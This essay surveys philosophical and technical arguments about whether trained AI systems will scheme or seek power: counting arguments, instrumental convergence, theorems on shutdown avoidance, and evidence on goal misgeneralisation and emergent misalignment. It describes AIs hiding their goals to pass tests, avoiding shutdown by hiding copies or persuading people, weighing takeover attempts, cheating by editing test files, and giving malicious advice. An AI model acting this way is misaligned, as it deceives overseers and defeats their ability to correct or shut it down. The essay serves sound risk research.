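Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. It is about neural networks, the large arrays of adjustable numbers that developers train to make modern AIs. A network must have learned something quite specific, such as how to add, to do well on problems it hasn't seen. A network that has only memorised its training problems can give any answers at all to new ones. So there are many more ways to memorise than to learn, and by this reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that memorise and then fail on anything new.

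They use an example from Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers (counting those with leading zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right, and the share of those that also get at least half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute. The network learned to add, which it would have had no realistic chance of doing if training were equally likely to produce any of these assignments.

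Wider networks usually do better on new problems, even though the argument also implies that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more wrong answers. Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data do exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some by rewarding networks for such failures. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new examples, although very similar networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did little better than guessing on new examples.

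Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They say that it works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often, and that nobody has designed training to produce each possible goal equally often. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies only to whatever most fundamentally explains the rest. This version could justify counting goals if an AI's goals explained its behaviour. We could then treat goals as equally likely without treating every pattern of answers as equally likely, so the comparison with memorising would fail.

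So they deny that goals are fundamental. On their view, an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and talk of its goal is our way of summarising them. They give several reasons:

- A network with a separate "slot" for its goal, which could hold any goal at all, would have to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its actual task. Training usually works better when the whole network specialises.
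- Even an AI that searches for plans with a high score may not pursue that score in any general way. They imagine a hospital program that considers many surgical plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Considering more plans wouldn't lead it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. It would be more likely to find a plan that fools its own estimate of risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. (The patients might not find this much of an improvement.)
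- The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because both catch the same insects where most black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that a frog has one precise aim. If it catches flies wherever it is likely to live, it is aimed at flies in every way that matters.

The frog shows why this doesn't settle the dispute. If two frogs are in a room full of flies and black beads, and one snaps only at the flies while the other also swallows the beads, they behave differently whether or not we say they have different goals. Pessimists worry about what an AI will do in situations unlike its training, and they can describe that worry without mentioning goals. Carlsmith also replied that represented goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, someone books a flight to New York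 because she wants to go there and sees that the flight will get her there. Belrose and Pope didn't mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. They later called this part of their essay a fallback for readers who still wanted some form of the principle.

### What the failed prediction shows

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's 25%. Carlsmith doubts that the parallel with memorising can justify such a low estimate. He thinks that before anybody knew how networks behaved, it was reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that they would memorise, even though that prediction turned out to be false.

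He returns to Bob, who now lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we should think Bob quite likely ate at a Chinese restaurant on Saturday. The town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrong about his leisure, but that is very little evidence about where he had dinner. Learning that he had gone out of his way to eat Mexican food in another city would be better evidence.

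A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose you give a 50% chance to the view that training is equally likely to produce each network that scores well, which makes both memorising and scheming almost certain. You give the other 50% to the view that training has strong tendencies you know nothing about, so memorising and scheming each have a 50% chance, independently of each other. Your probability of scheming is then 75%. If you learn that networks don't memorise, that rules out the first view, and your probability of scheming falls to 50%. To get near 0.1%, you would need evidence that whatever prevents memorising also prevents scheming.

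Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about what networks tend to learn. Networks tend to learn patterns in which a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. They also point out that deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning. The second point is weaker now that AIs routinely write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. But evidence of this kind could change the estimate a lot, and Carlsmith says he would rather see more of it than argue about the merits of counting.

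Scheming is also harder to notice than memorising. A network that has only memorised its training data does badly on new problems, so developers can see the failure. A scheming network can do well on new problems because it has learned skills that apply to them, including how to look trustworthy. The success of neural networks shows that abilities carry over to new situations, but it is weaker evidence that the intended motives do.

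### Weighting the count

Other defenders think Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier versions of the argument Carlsmith cites, agrees that we can't count patterns of answers as if they were equally likely. He instead counts the settings of a network's adjustable numbers. Different settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours generally have more settings than complicated ones.

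A tiny network with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. Suppose one behaviour requires three of the switches to be in certain positions and doesn't depend on the rest. The other seven can be set in 128 ways, so 128 settings produce it. If another behaviour requires all ten switches to be in certain positions, only one setting produces it. A random setting is therefore 128 times as likely to give the simpler behaviour. A rule for adding numbers is much simpler than memorising some sums and giving arbitrary answers to the rest, so on this way of counting we should expect networks to learn to add.

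It's less clear what this way of counting implies about goals. One commenter on the essay argued that it still favours the pessimists. A mind built to pursue whatever happens to be in its memory needs a shorter description than one built to pursue helpfulness, and almost anything in its memory would be a bad goal. But Carlsmith points out that any advanced AI will need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and so on to do its work. Once it has the concept of helpfulness, making that its goal may add very little complexity.

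Another commenter objected that people who weight goals by simplicity are no longer counting. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that it comes up heads about 60% of the time. A defender of counting replied that you always need some weighting, and that on every reasonable weighting he could think of, most goals are bad. The critic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out the things neural networks already do well. For example, chatbots whose instruction training was in English can usually follow instructions in other languages, even though there are countless ways that could have gone wrong.

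Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks we need to know how much of the space of settings produces schemers. That is much harder to work out than how many goals a schemer could have. According to Turner, Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space well enough to make such arguments effectively. Turner concludes that the existing counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that ordinary training produces schemers.

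His conclusion covers only systems that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback. Developers now train AIs much more extensively to act on their own, so his conclusion applies to fewer systems than it did in 2024. He doesn't claim that giving AIs good goals will be easy, and he worries about misuse and about people deliberately turning AIs into agents that carry out large projects.

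### Searching and drawing at random

Gyges (2026), in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the pessimists with creationists, who calculate that a working protein has perhaps a 1 in 10^150 chance of assembling itself. This calculation ignores that natural selection keeps small improvements, and that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution didn't have to make the second from scratch. Similarly, people build new AIs from human writing and from earlier AIs. Gyges thinks that with fairly small steps, things will go suddenly wrong only if people badly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand what they already have.

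Gyges traces the counting argument from Yudkowsky's 2008 writings to the 2025 book, which describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The last six words support this reading, because it is hard to see how anyone could dismiss every training method without relying on the number of bad goals. The barn example fits the reading less well, because there Yudkowsky and Soares count the goals that would lead an AI to do what its trainers rewarded, and they don't need to assume a random draw from all possible minds.

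The comparison with evolution helps the pessimists in one way. Natural selection is good at finding genes that get copied, whether or not they make anyone better off, and training is good at finding networks that score highly. That explains why we get capable AIs even though an enormous number of possible networks are useless, but it doesn't tell us whether a capable AI will be kind.

A 2026 forum post on counting arguments, which is less dismissive of them than Gyges is, gives a better biological example. Of all the sets of DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, and most would produce little more than blobs of brain. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common on Earth, because legs are useful and evolution produces them readily. The post expresses doubt that we know how hard it would be to set up a process that just as readily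 produces AIs that don't kill us. That seems right, and counting the possible kinds of AI won't tell us.

### When a count is evidence

Counting works in a lottery because the organisers design the draw to give every ticket the same chance. Without a reason like that, we need another way to choose a measure, which is a rule that assigns a weight to each possibility. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so a plain count isn't well defined. A real network has a finite number of possible settings, so in principle we could count those, but we would still need a reason to think that the share of settings that produce schemers indicates how often training produces them.

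The choice of measure can greatly change the estimated chance that an AI is friendly. In the discussion of that forum post, a defender of counting guessed that a superintelligent network with random settings would have about a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, that learning from human text would raise this to around 20%, and that further training would raise it to perhaps 50%. He said he had made up the numbers for illustration. But if they are even roughly right, we can learn almost nothing from the original count about the AI that people will actually build.

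Turner mentions some evidence that the share of settings that produce a behaviour is a reasonable guide to how often training produces it. If that holds for large AIs, and if someone could estimate the share that produces schemers, the estimate would be good evidence of how often training produces them. A more direct method would be to train a thousand AIs in the same way from different random starting points. If 300 turned out to be schemers, we should put the chance that the next one would be a schemer at about 30%. The count would be meaningful because the starting points were random, but it would apply only to AIs trained in much the same way. The experimenters would also need a way to recognise schemers, which would try to pass every test.

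## The case that almost any values would lead an AI to seek power

Many writers think we could predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its values, just as we can guess that a stranger at a railway station will want a ticket without knowing where she is going. The symmetry argument gives us no idea which future a superintelligence with unknown values would like best, but nearly every goal may call for the same things along the way, such as energy, computers and freedom from interference. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible does better if nobody can switch it off, and so does an agent that wants as few as possible.

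### Common means

In two papers from 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AIs are likely to have certain "basic drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal for a wide range of goals and in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five:

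- survival, because an agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around
- keeping its final goals, because it will do more for its present goals later if it still has them
- greater intelligence and better information, because they lead to better decisions
- better technology, because it gets more out of the same materials
- resources, because almost any project uses matter and energy.

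Bostrom allows exceptions to most of these. An agent that can rely on expert advice may not need to be intelligent itself. An agent's need for intelligence can also fall, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock for life. New technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it, and an agent that arrives late may find that rivals already own everything.

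He thinks the exceptions matter less for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could launch one self-copying probe and gradually collect the resources of a large part of the universe. Even a modest goal might give it a reason to do so. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them in a minute, but it could always use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources.

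Bostrom doesn't claim we could foresee the AI's actions in detail. We might know that it would try to acquire energy but have no idea how, just as a beginner can predict that a chess champion will try to win, but not which moves she will make.

### Two moves

Suppose an AI has to choose between two moves. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it running and lets it pick freely from *k* further outcomes. We know nothing about its values, so we treat its liking for each outcome, including shutdown, as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each of the *k* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be its favourite. It shuts itself down only if shutdown is the favourite, so the probability that it keeps its options open is

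*k*/(*k* + 1)

That is 50% if there is only one further outcome, 90% if there are nine, and 99% if there are ninety-nine.

This is consistent with Gallow's result that an agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way round, because that result applies to one-off decisions, in which the agent has no further say once it has acted. If a lottery chose among the nine outcomes, the AI would compare shutdown with their average, and it would be equally likely to prefer either. But the AI chooses the outcome itself, so it compares shutdown with the best of the nine, and the best of nine random draws usually beats a single one.

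The symmetry argument still holds for where the AI ends up. If staying on leads to nine further outcomes, there are ten possible end states including shutdown, and each has a probability of 1/10. We can therefore be 90% confident that the AI will keep itself running, but we have no idea which of the nine outcomes it will then choose.

So the example doesn't yet show that anyone is in danger. The AI is 90% likely to keep its options open, but the chance of catastrophe depends on how many of the nine further outcomes would require it to kill or subdue people. The chance is 80% if eight of them would, and 10% if only one would. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, that people are obstacles or resources on the way to most end states. Bostrom says in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and certainly are physical resources.

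An off switch makes the premise more plausible. If people are trying to shut the AI down, it has to avoid shutdown to reach any of the nine outcomes. But it might do so by hiding a copy of itself or by talking them out of it, so we would still need to know why it would choose a more harmful method.

### What random desires favour

Gallow looks for biases of this kind in his imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are a random draw. His fourth proposition shows that in a one-off decision, the less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it. This assumes that how much she likes each world is drawn from the same bell curve. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1, while an act with a hundred equally likely results scores 0.1.

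For example, suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of a hundred worlds, all different and all equally likely. Sia might love or hate the single world that A leads to. Her likes and dislikes among a hundred worlds will mostly cancel out, so B and C will seem middling to her. A is therefore usually her best option or her worst. On Gallow's assumptions, she has about a 48% chance of choosing A and about a 26% chance of choosing each of the others.

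His fifth proposition gives the minimum mentioned earlier, which is 25% when there are three acts. B and C are only just above it. No act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being chosen, because it has to beat every rival and has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

The maximum no longer applies when one choice leads to another, as the AI with the off switch shows. Gallow's own example is a game in which Sia sees a different prize each day. She can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices like this. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait, so she will probably wait. A "sophisticated" agent predicts which prize she would choose later and compares the first prize with that one. She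 will probably wait too, because the later prize would be the best of the rest.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her have whichever of two outcomes she likes better, while changing them leaves her only one, so she is more likely than not to keep them. The probability is 2/3 if each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite.

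Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence. Wanting more choices can even lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play roulette if she is resolute, because most plans begin that way. The example is rather artificial, since staying safe doesn't normally stop you from making more decisions. Gallow accepts that keeping options open and staying alive can coincide in particular cases, and they surely do in most.

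Gallow isn't convinced that any of these biases points towards human extinction. People might threaten Sia's desires in some ways and help her satisfy them in others. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. And a plan to kill everyone could leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people reacted. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

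### Measuring power

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is more truth in the thesis than Gallow allows. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His agent maximises expected utility and, like Sia, has random values, but how much it likes one outcome may depend on how much it likes another. He assumes only that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a pattern of preferences is, that no pattern is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

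He then considers an agent that must choose between two paths, and defines four senses in which one path can give it more power than the other.

| The more powerful path offers | How likely a random agent is to take it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other path offers, and more | More likely than not |
| A range that extends beyond the other path's in every direction | Certain, or as good as certain |
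| Every lottery the other path offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least as likely as not |
| A range that extends beyond the other path's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More likely than not |

Survival usually gives an agent more power in the first sense. A dead agent can't influence anything, so only one lottery is open to it, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's power in this sense, because the agent could always ignore it. Money or energy might give an agent more power in the second sense, extending its range in every direction, if it helped with every goal the agent could have.

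Relabelling lets us compare paths that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the result. Suppose one path gives a 1/2 chance of tea, a 1/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of nothing. The other lets you choose between two lotteries, each with a 1/6 chance of nothing. One gives a 1/3 chance of tea and a 1/2 chance of coffee, and the other gives a 1/6 chance of tea and a 2/3 chance of coffee. If we swap "tea" and "coffee" in the first path, the second path offers everything the first does and more. But someone who prefers tea will take the first path and someone who prefers coffee will take the second, so the odds are still even, because the extra option is no use to anyone who prefers tea.

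The first two senses will rarely settle a real choice, because most real options give up something. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* possible situations by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two paths. One path lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 25%, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

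An agent that hates one outcome and is perfectly happy with the other nine prefers the first path, which is certain to make it happy, while the second gives it only an 11/12 chance. An agent that cares about just one outcome prefers the second path, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of a 1/9 chance. The first agent wants power to prevent an outcome, while the second wants power to bring one about. We can't say which path a random agent will probably take unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

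The problem largely disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can prevent whatever it hates and get whatever it likes best, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an agent might still decline to seek it if failure would leave it much worse off or if it is already doing well. Suppose we score outcomes for an AI from 0 to 1, where a successful attempt to take over the world scores 1 and a failed attempt scores 0. An AI that expects 0.2 if it doesn't try will try if its chance of success is above 20%, while one that expects 0.95 will try only if its chance is above 95%.

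So the thesis applies better to an AI that could overpower everyone than to one of many AIs with roughly equal abilities. Among equals, seeking power is risky, and an agent that seeks it may have to give up other things it wants.

### Turner's theorem

Several of the formal arguments for power-seeking build on a model that Alexander Turner and four colleagues published in 2021. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, and rewards count for less the later they arrive. The discount rate, γ, is between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about the distant future. The power of a state *s* is

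(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward it gets for being in *s* now. The average covers all the reward functions we think the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) means that a state doesn't count as powerful just because it gives a high reward itself, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

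Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, because that is the average reward for staying there. A state from which the agent can move to any of nine others and stay in the best one has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine rewards.

Turner and his colleagues wanted results that didn't depend on how likely each reward function is, so they counted the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose there are three states, shutdown and two others, and the rewards are 5, 3 and 1. If the agent keeps running, it can settle in whichever of the other two states has the higher reward. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of the six possible assignments, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

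Their first theorem extends this to larger problems. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has more power under at least as many reassignments as the second. Their second theorem is that a move that keeps more futures open is best under at least as many reassignments as a move that keeps fewer open, provided that the agent can't reach either set of futures some other way. In many models shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so avoiding it is best under most reassignments.

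They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. This is much closer to the prediction that worries people.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
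2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would probably seek power from the claim that power would help them achieve almost any goal, but this inference isn't reliable. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

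The third claim is stronger still. Most people want some money and influence, few would do serious harm to get a lot more, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world for ever. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they would fail.

The bank robbery is an unfair test because Thorstad has ordinary human scruples, which a superintelligence might lack. The billionaire is a better example because Gallow could decline the money for purely selfish reasons. Some people reply that getting rich would take a superintelligence very little effort. Gallow answers that effort is a drawback only to someone who wants to avoid it, so this reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. That is right, but it doesn't help with an AI whose goal gives it nothing better to do with its time.

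Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim either. One of his three reasons is that Turner and his colleagues mainly show that agents would avoid shutdown. If an AI were already trying to disempower us, that would matter because we couldn't count on switching it off, but it doesn't explain why the AI would start. Another is that showing agents seek power in Turner's sense isn't enough, because an agent that wants to save the whales gains that kind of power just by getting into a better position to save them. Thorstad does accept that the argument would work if AIs saw the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown, and it isn't hard to imagine people being so determined to shut an AI down that it would be necessary.

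He also describes Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that replaces the shutdown state and in which the agent does nothing but, say, count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do outside, so Turner's theorem now implies that a random agent will tend to go in. In terms of the earlier example, if there are 91 dreams and nine outcomes outside, a random agent has a 91% chance of choosing a dream.

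If a real AI would behave like this, we could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. If it wouldn't, because it would see that all the dreams are much alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and we couldn't assume it would find shutdown unattractive merely because shutdown is a single state.

Defenders of the thesis can reply that an AI that cares about the outside world has no reason to distinguish one dream from another but may have strong preferences between outcomes outside, so the dreams should count as one option and the outside outcomes as many. I find this fairly convincing, but it depends on an assumption about what the AI cares about. Arguments from random values generally depend on such an assumption too. How much Tarsney's agents like one outcome can be related to how much they like another, but his assumptions treat all outcomes alike, so they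 don't imply that two dreams are more similar to each other than a dream is to a war.

Thorstad's remaining reason is that the number of reassignments that favour an act doesn't show how likely an agent is to do it. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a robber, or that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would greatly increase the number of reassignments that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence that has learned from reasonably good, if imperfect, training data.

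This objection is strong against anyone who treats the share of reassignments as the probability that a *trained* AI will avoid shutdown. It is weaker against someone who uses the theorem to answer the symmetry argument. That argument assumes we know nothing about the AI's values, so its defenders can't also rely on the AI having learned good ones.

### Enough and more than enough

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to the claim that extreme resources would promote nearly any goal. On one popular account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have struggled to say what the action should be compared with. If it is compared with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet it does when an applicant will get a job as long as he doesn't pester anyone about it. Sharadin's solution is that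 an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative.

He then imagines that almost any goal would give Brett a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. This sounds alarming if the poison is left out, but we needn't worry about it unless those are his only options.

Sharadin says it matters whether we compare extreme resources with none or with a moderate amount. Nearly every goal gives an agent a reason to prefer extreme resources to none, but an agent rarely has to choose between the two, and we could ensure that an AI never does by giving every AI a basic income. A preference for extreme resources over moderate ones would be dangerous, but he thinks many goals give an agent no reason for it. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar. He also argues that the main rival account of promotion,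 on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips is a partial answer. If promoting a goal just means making success more likely, then an AI that uses extra computers to recount its paperclips promotes its goal, even if it raises the probability of success only from 99.99% to 99.999%. Likewise, a millionaire could send a second person to another shop in case the first shop had run out of gum. Sharadin thinks such reasons, if they exist, are probably very weak, but a weak reason can still decide what an agent does if nothing counts against it.

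A tight deadline can give an AI a reason not to seek power. Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you some milk as soon as possible. She has no use for advanced technology, because inventing it would delay the milk. But an AI that wants you to have milk every morning for the next thousand years, or wants as many people as possible to have milk, has time to develop such technology, which can then help it achieve its goal.

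### Giving up a goal

Gallow finds the tendency to keep one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Rhyss, introducing a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They call their objection the timing problem. Instrumental rationality is about taking suitable means to the goals you have. An agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that one. Whether it should have kept the goal is a question about which ends to choose, and the argument from instrumental convergence isn't supposed to rely on any view about that.

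In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter couldn't see how the issue was more than a debate over words. He worries about an AI that wants something incompatible with human values, and wants it the way Gandhi wants to avoid murder, whether or not we call that a goal.

An everyday case suggests that the commenter is mostly right. A woman saving for a house knows that if she goes into a casino, she will start gambling and stop caring about the house. Once she has stopped caring, it isn't irrational for her not to save. But while she still wants the house, she has a good reason to stay out. The paperclip maximizer has the same kind of reason to avoid losing interest in paperclips.

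The timing problem is more serious for the claim that *any* rational agent would protect its goals. An AI could be good at choosing the means to a goal, yet pursue that goal only while it has it and not care what happens to the goal afterwards. Such an AI would work hard at making paperclips today and let its owners give it a different job tomorrow.

### When people are in the way

An AI with unknown values that will make further choices later is more likely to keep its options open than to close them off, so the symmetry argument about ends can't simply be applied to means. The prediction is strongest for an AI that cares about the outside world, has a goal it can always pursue further, and has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is weak for an AI with a deadline, a moderate goal or a strong dislike of controlling others.

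Even a power-seeking AI might not take any power from us. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting her pizza only if the others couldn't stop her. He suspects that agents at least partly compete for power whenever they want different things and won't defer to each other. He doesn't prove this, and he leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower everyone else.

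Whether an AI that wants to know the digits of pi would seek power can depend on a detail of its goal. If it wants a trillion digits by Friday, it can get them with the computers it has, and it would be foolish to start a war with humanity first. If it wants as many digits as possible, however long that takes, it could use every power station and acre of land that people keep for themselves to calculate more. It might still leave us alone if we were useful to it or too dangerous to attack, but Bostrom warns that it would turn on us as soon as it expected to calculate more digits that way.

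## Where an AI's values come from

Whether an AI wants a trillion digits of pi by Friday or as many digits as possible depends on how it came to want them. We know a lot about how companies make today's most capable AIs, so we are less ignorant than the symmetry argument assumes.

Most of these AIs start as large language models, which learn to predict text, mostly written by humans. Developers then train them on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. People choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, but they can't directly choose the values the model ends up with.

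Training makes a rewarded goal more likely than its opposite. If developers reward a model for curing diseases, they are much more likely to get one whose goal is to cure diseases than one whose goal is to spread them, because a model trying to spread them would score badly unless it hid its goal.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about which goals, besides helping people, would also score well in training. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to want to help people, to hinder them openly, or to get high scores by any means. Training rules out open hindrance, but the other two goals both score well, so each now has a probability of 1/2. Optimists such as Thorstad and Heylighen think that learning from human text makes real helpfulness much more likely than goals that only look like it. Yudkowsky and Soares think there are far too many of those other goals for that. Listing more of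 them would lower the probability of helpfulness, but that result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Looking at what training has produced so far is a better way to settle the matter.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

Developers sometimes reward something other than what they want, which is known as reward misspecification. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an agent meant to water tomatoes. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes were visible, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

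Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as an agent keeping its abilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong objective. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported on an agent that learned to play a video game by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still headed right. In another of their games, an agent had to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

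The two problems need different remedies. More training would only have made the first agent better at wearing a bucket, whereas the coin agent needed more varied training. Putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. This is encouraging because the agent learned the intended goal even though countless strange goals would also have fitted the new levels. But the experimenters knew they had to vary the coin's position. To tell a helpful superintelligence from one that is waiting for a chance to seize power, developers might have to vary whether it has that chance, which is hard to stage convincingly.

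These agents were small networks that had no information about anything outside their games. Thorstad argues that language models are much less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

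This shows that a model can interpret a careless instruction charitably, but a careless reward is more dangerous because it changes the model itself, even if the model understands what was intended. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models worked on mathematical problems and could also edit the files that tested their answers. Models that could do the mathematics stopped doing it and cheated, because cheating earned the same reward with less effort. The paper covers only one kind of cheating and leaves open whether the habit would spread beyond code.

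### Bad code and villains

Training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though it gave the models only scores and no bad answers to copy. A score carries much less information than a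 written answer, so the researchers suspect that general malice was already represented in the model and easy to bring out.

They then used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's activity down into about 2.1 million features, and found ten that strongly controlled the malicious behavior. The most powerful seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the malicious models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four other models. When they searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

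This matters for the earlier calculation about a future that needs ten features. If a model acquired each of its values independently, learning to write insecure code would not have changed its views on bank robbery. Instead, its values changed together, which makes it easier to get them all right at once, but also to lose them all. In this case they were easy to restore, since 200 good examples were enough to suppress the malice that came from insecure code.

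Later training affects which of the characters in human writing an AI comes to resemble, which complicates Heylighen's hope that an AI will pick up human values from that writing. A tyrant's values are also human, and a superintelligence that had them would be a catastrophe.

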